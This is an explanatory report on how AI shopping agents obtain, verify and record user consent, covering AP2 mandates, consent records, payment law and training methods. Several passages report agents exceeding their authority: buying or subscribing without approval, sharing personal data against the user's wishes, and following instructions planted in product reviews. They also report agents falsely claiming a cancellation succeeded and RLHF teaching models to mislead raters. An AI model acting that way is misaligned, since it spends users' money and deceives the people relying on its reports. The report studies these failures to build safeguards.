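> Your request: "Book me a hotel in Boston for March 11 to 14, under $200 a night, with free cancellation."
>
> Booking: Harbor Lane Hotel, one queen room, Thursday, March 11 to Sunday, March 14. $652 with tax, on your Visa ending 4417.
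>
> What I changed: no room under $200 had free cancellation, so I dropped that condition. [See the hotel's cancellation terms]
>
> What I assumed: your $200 limit is before tax. With tax, this room costs $217 a night.
>
> Alternative: the same room with free cancellation until March 9 costs $231 a night before tax, or $797 in total.
>
> [Pay $652, no refund] [Pay $797, free cancellation] [Don't book]

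The evidence for these changes varies in strength:

| Change | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Gives the exact hotel, dates and total | Exact details cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3% (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Quotes the request and shows what the agent changed | Adding the instruction and earlier steps cut them further, to 32.5% (Hossain and colleagues) |
| States the possible loss in one sentence | Unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%, but this last gain is uncertain (Hossain and colleagues) |
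| Lists the assumption about tax | People recognised 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, against 39% with a flowchart, in a very small study (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| Links to the hotel's terms instead of showing a green tick | An alert helped much more when checking was easy (Li and colleagues) |
| Offers a refundable room | People overlooked options that the agent had not chosen (Tang and colleagues) |

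The research gives less reason to worry about scarcity claims such as "only 2 rooms left". In Tang and colleagues' study, 91% of people resisted one when they worked alone, and everyone did when overseeing the agent. The agent should still leave such claims out of the confirmation, because they take up space and don't help the user judge whether the room suits her. None of these experiments compared button labels, so the case for "Pay $652, no refund" over "Continue" rests on consumer law and common sense.

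Most bookings don't need such a long message. If the agent had found a room that met every condition, it could have written "Harbor Lane Hotel, March 11 to 14, $652 with tax, free cancellation until March 9" and labeled the button "Pay $652".

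## Carrying out exactly what was approved, and recording it

Suppose the user who wanted a Boston hotel looks at the two rates and presses "Pay $797, free cancellation". Her agent now has to book that room on those terms. Before the agent pays, the hotel could raise the price or move the cancellation deadline, and the agent could make a mistake or follow hidden instructions on a web page. Researchers have found systems that carried out a different action from the one the user approved.

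Software can tie an approval to one action in five steps:

1. **Fix the details.** The agent gets a final offer from the seller, with the room, dates, total price, cancellation terms and the time the offer expires.
2. **Show them.** A *trusted confirmation screen*, which is an interface outside the language model's control, shows the action and collects the approval. It takes its text from the seller's offer, not from the agent's summary.
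3. **Sign them.** When the user approves, the screen's software adds a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this code, and it stops matching if anyone alters the offer.
4. **Compare.** Just before payment, software checks the order against the signed offer.
5. **Ask again** if anything differs.

The comparison usually uses a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from data. Changing "free cancellation until March 9" to "until March 2" produces a different hash, so software can detect the change by comparing the two hashes.

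A strict comparison also rejects changes that the user would welcome, such as a total of $790. If she doesn't want to be asked twice, she can approve "up to $797" with every other detail fixed. The agent shouldn't decide which changes are harmless, because a lower price can come with worse terms. At this hotel, the cheaper rate was nonrefundable. If the agent books that rate anyway, the booking is an *unsupported action*, a binding action that no valid consent covers.

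### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that builds these steps into the software of agents, sellers and payment companies. Google announced it in September 2025 and later gave it to an industry association that develops login standards, as Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is turning it into a payments specification. The current version, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has five roles:

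- The *shopping agent* finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and checks that the agent may use them.
- The *merchant* sets the price and terms, and checks that the agent may buy these items.
- The *merchant payment processor* takes the payment and checks that the user's authorisation covers this order.
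- The *trusted surface* is the trusted confirmation screen.

One company can play several roles. A language model normally runs the shopping agent and may run the merchant's side, the processor or the credential provider, but it must not run the trusted surface. A model's output varies, and hidden text on a web page can influence it. If a model controlled the trusted surface, it could show the user the refundable room while submitting the nonrefundable one for signature. It could also infer an approval the user never gave, as Claude did with the email draft.

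AP2 therefore treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to do the checking. When the agent's supplier signs on the user's behalf, AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires the supplier to keep the signing key where the agent can't use it without the screen.

The screen can't make the agent choose well, because the agent prepares the content that the screen shows. If the agent picks a hotel in the wrong city, the screen will display that hotel accurately. The screen's software also needs to check that the text shown to the user matches the mandate to be signed. In one of AP2's examples, the purchase of a $150 Holland Lop rabbit, the agent sends these as separate objects. A screen that displayed one and signed the other without comparing them would offer little protection. The example's text gives the rabbit's name, quantity and price but nothing about returns.

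Each purchase needs two mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers how she pays and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network.

A *closed* mandate authorises one final transaction, while an *open* mandate sets limits for a transaction the agent has yet to find. The user approves closed mandates when she gives fresh approval and open ones when she gives standing permission. Under standing permission, the agent later signs closed mandates that must stay within her limits.

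### The hotel booking, with the user present

For the Boston booking, the agent first asks the hotel for a final offer on each of the two rates. The purchase then follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The hotel signs each offer, which proves that it proposed those terms.
2. The agent gets the list of available cards from the credential provider and selects the Visa ending 4417.
3. The agent prepares the mandates and passes them to the trusted confirmation screen.
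4. The user chooses the $797 rate and approves with her fingerprint. The screen signs both mandates for that rate. Each contains the hash of the hotel's offer, so neither works for another order.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel, which compares the approved terms with the current order.
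7. If they match, the hotel starts the payment. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order and takes $797.
8. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the hotel raises the total to $812 after the user approves, the comparison in the sixth step fails, and the agent needs a new offer and a new approval. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects AP2 to a wider standard for online shopping, forbids either side from switching to an unprotected checkout once both have agreed to use mandates. The agent therefore can't respond to a failed check by making an ordinary card payment in the same session.

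The comparison is weaker for terms than for prices. Under UCP, the merchant compares the order's identifier, totals and items. The signed offer must also include links, such as one to the terms of service, but the signature doesn't cover the text behind them. If the hotel rewrites its cancellation page in January, the link and the signature won't change. The hotel should therefore put the cancellation deadline in the offer itself, and the agent should save a copy of the full terms.

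Offers also expire. Under UCP, they expire after six hours unless the merchant sets another time. A user who ignores the request all day should see a new request with current details, even if the price hasn't changed.

### A shoe purchase under a standing limit

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that the agent completes on its own. The user wants a particular pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The limits she approves, and the order that follows, appear in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate*:

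| | What the user approved | What the agent bought |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of the gold sneakers, women's size 9 | The same |
| Seller | Demo Merchant | The same |
| Price | At most $200 | $199 |
| Time | Within one hour | Payment signed after 13 seconds, order after 19 |

The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent that stole copies of the mandates couldn't use them. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs closed mandates with its secret key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the item and the seller, and the credential provider checks the price and the payee.

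If the merchant's reply gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether it has bought the shoes, and if it tries again, the user may get two pairs. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse the permission until it receives a signed rejection, so it must find out what happened to the order. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* adds that the software must protect receipts from the agent's language model, which could otherwise alter a receipt and buy again.

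AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for the task. For longer-lasting permissions, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends giving the user a way to manage her active mandates and stresses notifying her even when the agent acts alone.

AP2's limit types cover payments well. A user can restrict the amount, the payee, the card, the payment dates, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. For the order, she can restrict only the merchants and the items. The sample order comes with "30-day returns", but if the merchant had changed this to "final sale", the purchase would still have met every limit she approved.

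Developers can define new types of limit, such as "refundable only". A merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet, and can then bring the user back to approve the final order herself. This is the right default, because ignoring unknown limits would remove the user's protection without her knowing.

Even a simple permission, such as "reorder coffee when it runs low, up to $20 a month", can be hard to express. AP2's monthly setting requires about a month between purchases, so it would block a second $9 bag two weeks after the first. If the user allows purchases at any time with a yearly budget of $240, the agent could spend all of it in January. The user could instead approve twelve mandates at once, each with a $20 budget for a different month.

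An agent can also overspend if its software misreads the units of an approved limit. AP2 defines the maximum price in whole cents, so $200 is 20000, but its own example uses a maximum of 100.50. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000 instead of $200.

### Checking the evidence in a dispute

Suppose the hotel guest cancels on March 8, a day before the deadline, and the hotel keeps her $797 because it thinks she booked the nonrefundable rate. Under AP2, whoever examines the dispute should verify the checkout mandate, recompute the hash of the hotel's offer, and check that the payment mandate contains the same hash. Each receipt must also match its mandate. If everything matches, the hotel signed an offer with free cancellation until March 9 and the guest's approval covered it, so the hotel has very little basis for keeping her money.

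AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these files or how an investigator gets them. The guest's bank may have the payment mandate without the checkout mandate, which goes to the hotel. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Verifiable Intent, a companion framework contributed by Mastercard, should help. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that it lets card issuers, networks and merchants check a user's authorisation without relying on one company's private logs.

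It also matters who holds the signing key. AP2 lets the agent's supplier sign for the user after she approves on the supplier's screen. That signature is reasonable evidence in a dispute with the hotel, but weak evidence if the user says the supplier never asked her, because the supplier made it. A signature from a key on her own phone would be more convincing.

### What goes into a consent record

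A *consent record* is the stored evidence of what the user saw, who agreed, to what, when, and what the agent then did. Mandates and receipts supply much of it, but neither mandate has a standard field for the user's original instruction. A complete record for the hotel booking could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | User account 20871, confirmed by fingerprint on her phone; shopping agent version 5.1 |
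| Instruction | "Book me a hotel in Boston for March 11 to 14, under $200 a night, with free cancellation." |
| Exact text shown | The whole confirmation, including both rates, what the agent changed and assumed, and all three buttons |
| Version of terms | Harbor Lane Hotel booking conditions of November 3, 2026: saved copy and its hash |
| User's response | Pressed "Pay $797, free cancellation" |
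| Time | Shown December 7, 2026, 9:10:05 a.m. Eastern; approved 9:10:48 |
| Action executed | One queen room, March 11 to 14, 2027, free cancellation until March 9; $797 charged to Visa ending 4417 at 9:10:55 |
| Receipt | Hotel order HL-20417, payment P-88203, both signed receipts |
| Later withdrawal | March 8, 2027, 10:02 a.m.: user cancelled. 10:03: hotel confirmed a full refund |

In this record, the user asked for a room under $200 a night and got one at $231. Someone who saw only the instruction and the receipt would conclude that the agent had ignored her limit. The exact text shows that the agent told her about the difference and offered her a choice.

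The code that runs the confirmation screen and the payment should write these entries. If the language model wrote "user agreed to the price", nobody could tell whether the user really had. Later events should be added as new entries without changing the old ones, and the user should get a copy of everything.

Withdrawing consent before payment stops the purchase. After payment, the user can only cancel on whatever terms the hotel and the law allow. If she withdraws a standing permission, future purchases stop but past ones remain.

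A company's agent should store the customer's question, its own exact answer and the policy in force at the time. Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it never filed the terms it relied on.

Each company can keep complete records of its own part in a transaction and still not see the whole. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's supplier has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes turning the instruction into limits that every company can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and having the user approve those limits before the agent starts. The companies'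 records should then refer to the same task.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would partly address this. According to Fortune, it would generally require agents with delegated access to keep real-time records and would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying the agents' authority. It would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

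### Spoken consent

Users increasingly speak to their agents, and companies' agents sell by phone. US telemarketing law has long dealt with the problem of proving that someone said yes. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule, a seller that wants to take money from a customer's bank account without using a card can rely on a recorded oral authorisation. The recording must show that the customer agreed and that she heard:

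- an accurate description of what she was buying
- the number, dates and amounts of the payments
- her name and the account the seller would use
- a phone number for questions
- the date of the authorisation.

The rule is stricter when a free trial turns into a paid plan and the telemarketer already has the customer's card details. The customer must then state at least the last four digits of the account number and expressly agree to the charge, and the seller must record the entire call. An agent with a stored card is in much the same position, because it can charge the user without asking for anything.

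The rule has many exemptions and doesn't cover a user who talks to her own agent, but its format works there too. For the video editor, a voice agent could say: "This is free until December 21. Then Northlight Video charges your Visa $14.99 every month until you cancel. To agree, please say the last four digits of that card." The answer "4417" is better evidence than "yes", which could be a reply to something else. The digits are much weaker evidence if the user's own agent answers the seller's call, since the agent also knows them.

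The agent should keep the question along with the answer. It should also keep the audio with the transcript, because speech recognition can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". It should tell people that it is recording. California and some other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded.

### How long to keep the record

The required period for keeping records of consent varies by law. Telemarketers must keep them, including a copy of the request as the customer received it, for five years, up from two before 2024. California requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to keep proof of consent for three years or until one year after the contract ends, whichever is later. If a Californian starts the video editor plan in December 2026 and cancels in June 2030, the seller must keep the proof until June 2031. Hospitals must keep signed HIPAA authorisations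 for at least six years.

These rules bind sellers and hospitals, and no general rule sets how long a user's agent must keep its records. A sensible choice is to keep them for as long as someone could still sue, which is usually four years for a sale of goods in the US and six years for most contracts in England. The agent can delete a receipt for $4 batteries much sooner. It should keep the record of a gym's liability release for as long as an injury claim is possible.

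Keeping everything for years conflicts with privacy law and is also risky, since consent records show where someone travels and what she buys. The GDPR requires companies to be able to prove consent, but also to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. They can refuse a deletion request when they need the data for legal claims, which is a good reason to keep the hotel record but not the user's whole chat history.

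An agent can satisfy both aims fairly well by storing the fields in the table and little else. The hotel record doesn't need her calendar, her emails or the 40 hotels she didn't choose. If she mentioned a back injury while asking for a ground-floor room, the record can include the room request without the injury. Each company should also receive only its own part of the record. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the limits a company needs to check, so a merchant doesn't learn which other shops the user would have accepted.

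Under AP2, payment companies receive a hash of an order instead of its contents, which helps protect privacy. Someone could still compute the hashes of likely orders and look for a match, so AP2 requires a type of signature that adds randomness to each order. A hash is useless as evidence once nobody has the original text, because nobody can recover the terms from it.

### Anumati and chained records

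AP2 records purchases, but agents also accept terms that govern what they may do later, such as whether they may store a service's data, and those terms change. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a system for recording acceptance of such terms. Kadaboina had earlier built one for human users at a consumer technology company. It recorded exactly which version each user accepted and when, but the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, and the records couldn't show whether users had understood the terms.

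Anumati uses three kinds of record:

- A **policy document** lists the service's terms as separate clauses that software can read, with a version number and a hash.
- An **acceptance record** contains the agent's response to every clause, including whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
- An **adherence event** documents a decision about one action. It names the relevant clause, permits or refuses the action or refers it to someone else, and gives a reason.

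Each acceptance record points to the one before it, forming a chain. Suppose version 1 of the video editor's terms lets the company store clips for 30 days, and version 2 also lets it train AI on them. The agent must respond to version 2 before it continues. If it disputes the training clause, the service blocks the features that clause governs, and the agent can keep using the rest. The old acceptance stays in the chain, so anyone can see which terms applied on a given day. The agent must also respond again if its model, tools or settings change, because a new model may interpret the same clause differently.

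Kadaboina tested the idea with two agents and a policy that banned behavioural profiling. The calling agent blocked its own profiling request before sending it and went ahead with a statistical analysis. Checking a chain of 20 acceptance records took less than half a millisecond. A separate computer check of the design found no way for an agent to act without consent, though it covered only a few policy versions and events.

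The proposal would make it much easier to find out which terms an agent accepted. Its evidence of understanding is weak because the agent itself fills in the box marked "understood", yet Kadaboina lists understanding as "verified". The written reason for a decision may also differ from what caused the model's choice. In the test, a language model interpreted the clauses and could have given different answers on another run. Signatures are optional, and the signature field was empty in the sample record.

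Anumati also never deletes a record, which is hard to reconcile with privacy law if the agent's written reasons contain personal data. It records the software's response to the terms rather than the user's, so the user still needs to hear about any clause that would matter to her.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered it since. AP2 goes slightly further and treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user "saw". The mandates show what the screen received, which is good evidence of what it displayed if it worked properly, but they can't show that the user read or understood the text.

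A signature also can't show that the agent judged well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks her agent to book a family vacation within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. She authorised the spending and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, but she didn't get the trip she wanted.

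Wagman proposes mandates that also state priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the flight booking if the airline or the user's own software could check it. But no list covers everything, and few people would think to write down the distance to the beach. A signature also doesn't show whether a hotel paid for its place in the agent's results, so Wagman wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty and to disclose paid influence.

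### Who pays when a purchase is authorised but wrong

Wagman published that example in November 2026, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. The same week, a panel at a US banking conference discussed who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. According to PYMNTS, credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The difference comes from two federal statutes, the Truth in Lending Act for credit cards and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act for debit cards:

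| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | She owes at most $50 | She owes at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss; waiting can cost $500 or more |
| Someone she let use the card spent too much | She owes the money if that person had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if she benefited | She generally owes it all, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer use the card |
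| The seller didn't deliver as agreed | She can dispute the charge and withhold payment while the bank investigates | The statute doesn't cover this, so she relies on the card network's rules or the bank's own policy |
| The seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered | No clear remedy | No clear remedy |

Congress wrote both statutes with people in mind, and it isn't settled how the second row applies to software. Suppose a user limits her agent to $500 and it buys a $620 ticket. With a credit card, the bank would argue that giving the agent the card created apparent authority. With a debit card, the bank could argue that she gave the agent access and has to accept what it did. She would also be without the money until the bank resolved the dispute or gave her a provisional credit. A credit card is therefore usually safer for an agent to use, preferably through a token limited to one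 purchase. PYMNTS reports a concern that software given a shopping task could get more access to a bank account than the purchase needs.

Neither card helps with the vacation, because the sellers did nothing wrong under the orders they received. At the conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That argument is persuasive when the instruction was clear, since the provider designed the agent and the user can't inspect it, but much less so when the user said only "somewhere near the beach". A provider that had to pay for every disappointment would also have a reason to ask for approval constantly, and some users would blame the agent after changing their minds.

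Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made whichever side had not adopted them pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the agent protocols will themselves settle who bears the loss, because each would prefer it to fall on someone else.

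When an agent books flights for the wrong weekend, a consent record would often show who could have prevented the loss. If the agent never showed the user the dates, its provider should pay, because one line of text would probably have prevented the mistake. If the screen clearly showed a different weekend from the one she had asked for, she had a fair chance to stop the booking and has a weaker claim. If the airline changed the dates after she approved them, the airline should pay.

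Some mistakes will get through even when everyone behaves reasonably. If 2% of bookings contain an error and the user misses 30% of those, as estimated earlier, the expected loss on a $400 ticket is $2.40 per booking. A provider could cover these mistakes by charging a fee of about that much, plus the expense of handling claims.

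## Training an agent to ask, and to wait for the answer

A wallet can withhold payment until the user approves, but many binding actions don't go through a wallet. An agent can cancel an insurance policy, accept new contract terms or start a paid plan using a card the seller already has on file. Unless other software blocks the action, the user's protection depends on whether the language model stops to ask.

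### The behaviour to aim for

Suppose a user tells her agent on December 7: "Cancel my meal-kit subscription." Cancelling today costs $40. Cancelling on January 4 is free, but she will have to pay $62 for one more box first. The seller's page also offers three months at half price. The agent should:

1. **Recognise the binding action.** Cancelling ends a contract, and taking the half-price offer would extend one. She asked only to cancel, and she may not know about the fee.
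2. **Gather the facts.** The agent finds the fee, the dates and the price of the last box before it interrupts her.
3. **Ask once, and specifically.** "Cancelling today costs $40. On January 4 it's free, but you'd pay $62 for one more box first. Today, January 4, or keep it?"
4. **Treat silence or an unclear reply as no.** "Hm, okay" doesn't choose a date, so the agent leaves the subscription alone and asks which one she meant. Silence can mean yes only if she agreed to that beforehand.
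5. **Act only within the answer.** If she picks today, the agent pays the $40 fee and declines the half-price offer. If the fee has risen to $50, it asks again.
6. **Report what happened.** The agent tells her the subscription is cancelled only once the seller has confirmed it. Otherwise it might write: "I couldn't cancel. The site failed at the last step, so your next box is still due."

A binding action can be hard to recognise, because an innocent request may lead to a purchase. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied an Austrian newspaper's website and told agents to sign up for any sweepstake they found there. The only sweepstake offered a chance to win a trip to people who bought a digital subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each subscribed in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in seven. Gemini didn't subscribe in the other three because it didn't recognise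 the offer as a sweepstake.

The agents paid when they could not finish the task any other way. In two other tasks, a subscription would have opened a paywalled sports article, but none of them bought one. The prompt also included fictitious card details "if you need it", which a model could reasonably read as some permission to spend. These models are now old, but the mistake is still useful to train against, because a user can want to enter a prize draw without agreeing to pay for a newspaper.

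Even when the user wants to subscribe, a general instruction may not be enough, because agents can choose different plans. In tasks that didn't specify a plan, Gemini chose the top tier in 20 of 27 sign-ups, while Claude chose the cheapest in 24 of 30.

### Four ways to teach it

The quickest method is to write a policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's request. A policy might require the agent to show the renewal price and wait for a yes before it starts any trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company supplies its confirmation policy this way partly so that it can change the rules quickly. Businesses that build on the model can also write their own policies. But a written rule works only if the model detects that the rule applies to the current page.

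Developers can also train the model to imitate example conversations. These teach it what a good question looks like, and pairs of similar examples teach it when to ask. In one example, the agent might enter a free prize draw at once. In the other, the draw requires a subscription, so the agent stops to ask. OpenAI (2025) trained the second version of Operator, its web-browsing agent, on datasets designed to teach it "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals". A model trained only on flawless conversations gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

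In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like it. This suits qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a confirmation is clear. It can also teach dishonesty. A rater who sees only the final message will probably prefer "Your subscription is cancelled" to "I couldn't cancel", even if the cancellation failed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human ratings can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to detect. Raters should therefore see the record of what the agent did.

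With *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts whole tasks in a simulated shop or service desk, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method can teach a sequence of steps, such as looking up the fee, asking, waiting and then checking the receipt. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company used example-based training to teach Operator to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning to teach it to correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. The danger is that the model learns whatever raises the score, including shortcuts the designers never considered.

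### A simulated service desk

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, became the best-known test of a company's agent at a service desk. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy and can change orders or bookings in a database. Before any such change, the policy requires it to list the details and get an explicit yes.

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also tested consistency by repeating tasks, and GPT-4o solved fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight attempts. Consistency matters for consent because a company's agent repeats the same kind of transaction all day.

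The successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds tasks in which a telephone company's customers must change settings on their own phones while the agent guides them. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 solved 96.7% of those tasks, so they are of little use for comparing newer models.

τ-bench mainly compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that changes the right booking without asking for consent can still pass. Training on that score alone would not directly reward the agent for asking.

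### A shop that works against the user

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) scores consent directly and tests a user's agent on a platform that has its own interests. Liu published the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch, and the new results replace the originals.

A scripted user asks for something like a hotel room or a plumber. She has a fixed budget, wants the cheapest option that meets her requirements, and wants the agent to ask before it shares two particular personal details. In about a fifth of the situations, she also wants to approve any charge above a certain amount. The agent can view options, ask her questions, fill in an order, confirm it and report back. Each of the 192 booking situations runs once in a plain version and nine more times with one thing changed, such as a countdown timer or a form with unnecessary fields, so any consistent difference in the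 results is due to that change.

An agent succeeds only if it places the right order, shares nothing unnecessary, gets every approval it needs, stays within its authority and reports accurately. Liu counts needless questions separately. Some simple rule-based programs show what is possible:

| Program | Success | Needless questions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Asks exactly when required | 100% | 0 |
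| Asks before every step | 100% | 2.12 |
| Never asks | 51% | 0 |

Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, succeeded in 2% to 82% of 1,510 test episodes. The more successful models tended to ask fewer needless questions (a rank correlation of −0.67). This is partly because the smallest models got stuck and repeated themselves, but the pattern holds when Liu counts each question only once. The best model asked 82% of the required questions and almost no needless ones. Training should therefore teach a model to tell required questions from needless ones, because simply making it ask more would not help much.

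The most common breach was submitting a personal detail that the user had wanted to approve first, which happened in 22% of plain episodes. Across the whole benchmark, the seller needed the detail in 97.9% of such cases, so the user would have said yes if asked. When the user's stored preferences included "Ask me before you book one", the agents asked in only 46% of episodes.

Requests for data did the most damage. When a form had two extra fields marked "recommended", the agent sent an unnecessary detail in 58% of episodes, up from 2.4%, and success fell by 14 percentage points. Product reviews containing instructions for AI assistants cut success by 8 points. When such a review requested personal details, at least one detail reached the seller 41% of the time.

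Sales pressure had much less effect. Countdown timers raised purchases of a more expensive alternative from 11% to 14%, and a sponsored label raised them to 12%. Liu suggests that the user's firm rule to take the cheapest qualifying option may have protected the agents. When the user didn't want a preselected extra, the agents still bought it in 11.3% of bookings.

Liu then tried to improve two of the models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-9B, with extra instructions. Telling them to ask when unsure, or not to bother the user, changed the number of needless questions by at most 0.3 per episode. On Qwen, "ask when unsure" raised needless questions from 0.68 to 0.96 per episode, and the model still asked 35% of the required questions. A checklist of the six things to get right raised success by 9 points on Gemma and 5 points on Qwen. Software that hid promotions, reviews and optional form fields raised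 it by 5 and 4 points, respectively. But the best of these measures closed only 15% of the gap between a model and the program that asks exactly when required.

Liu also tested cancellations. The difficult version showed the benefits the user would lose, offered a discount or a pause, and then presented an exit survey. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 episodes. When the user had not, agents accepted the discount or the pause in 168 of 1,343 episodes, nearly all of them from three models. Those models evidently did not interpret "Please cancel" as refusing a discount.

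In 184 of the 440 difficult episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. The smallest model made 108 of these false reports, but Gemma-4-26B, one of the more successful models at booking, also made 13. Nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. A user who believes a false report will keep paying until she notices the charge.

These results probably understate what the leading models can do, because Liu tested only open-weight models, with reasoning turned off or set low. But the simulated user makes the task easier, because it always answers correctly and never gets tired of questions.

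### A reward for asking well

A simulated shop like Liu's can also train an agent if each attempt gets a suitable reward, for example:

R = S − 2V − 0.1N − 2F

- S is 1 if the final state is what the user wanted, and 0 otherwise.
- V is the number of times the agent acted without the consent it needed.
- N is the number of needless questions.
- F is 1 if the final report is false, and 0 otherwise.

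The weights here are only illustrative, but applying them to Liu's programs shows how much they matter. The program that never asks makes the right choice 95% of the time but commits about 0.56 consent or authority violations per episode, so its average reward is 0.95 − 2 × 0.56, or −0.17. None of the three programs makes false reports.

| Penalties | Asks when required | Always asks | Never asks | Asks if the chance that consent is needed exceeds |
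|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation 2, needless question 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.17 | 5% |
| Violation 2, needless question 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0% |
| Violation 0.05, needless question 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.92 | 91% |

The last column matters most, because a real model is often unsure whether it needs consent. Let *r* be the chance that it does. The expected penalty is r × (violation penalty) for acting without asking and (1 − r) × (question penalty) for asking. The model scores better by asking when r is greater than the question penalty divided by the sum of the two penalties. This calculation ignores the smaller effect of asking on the final state.

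If needless questions carry no penalty, the model scores best by asking whenever there is any doubt, so training produces an agent that always asks. If the penalty for needless questions is high and the penalty for violations is low, the model should ask only when it estimates a more than 91% chance that it needs consent. Its estimate will rarely be that high, so it learns to almost never ask. A designer can cause the same problem by penalising every question, including the required ones.

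The definition of consent needs as much care as its weight in the score. If any "yes" counts, the model can ask "Shall I go ahead?" and then buy something the user didn't agree to. The scoring program should check that the question included the final details, that the user agreed to them, and that the order matched them. The simulated users should sometimes refuse, change their minds, give vague replies or not answer, because training gives the model no reason to wait for an answer that is always yes.

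Even a sensible penalty can fail if a reward outweighs it. Suppose a company also gives its sales agent 5 points for every new subscriber. After a 2-point penalty, signing someone up without consent would still earn the agent 3 points. It is safer to give no reward for a sale without valid consent.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has published results on how its agents handle confirmation since it launched Operator. Its main measure is *recall*, the share of actions needing confirmation where the agent asked for it. The figures below come from its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

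| System | Date | Recall, general | Recall, financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given |
| Operator with the o3 model | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The general figure hardly changed in 18 months. Small differences mean little, because the tests may have changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also gives slightly lower figures for both versions of Operator than the company first reported. OpenAI thinks its test understates the ChatGPT agent's true rate, too. None of these figures measures needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

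Confirmations still help. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

But an agent trained to ask first can fail to do so even on an ordinary purchase. Operator reportedly bought $31.43 worth of groceries for a user who had asked only for a price comparison (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1028*). OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards.

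More recent tests are harder for the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the written confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Astra did about as well without the policy as Sol did with it, which suggests that training can build in much of what a prompt would otherwise supply. Astra is also a more capable model, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

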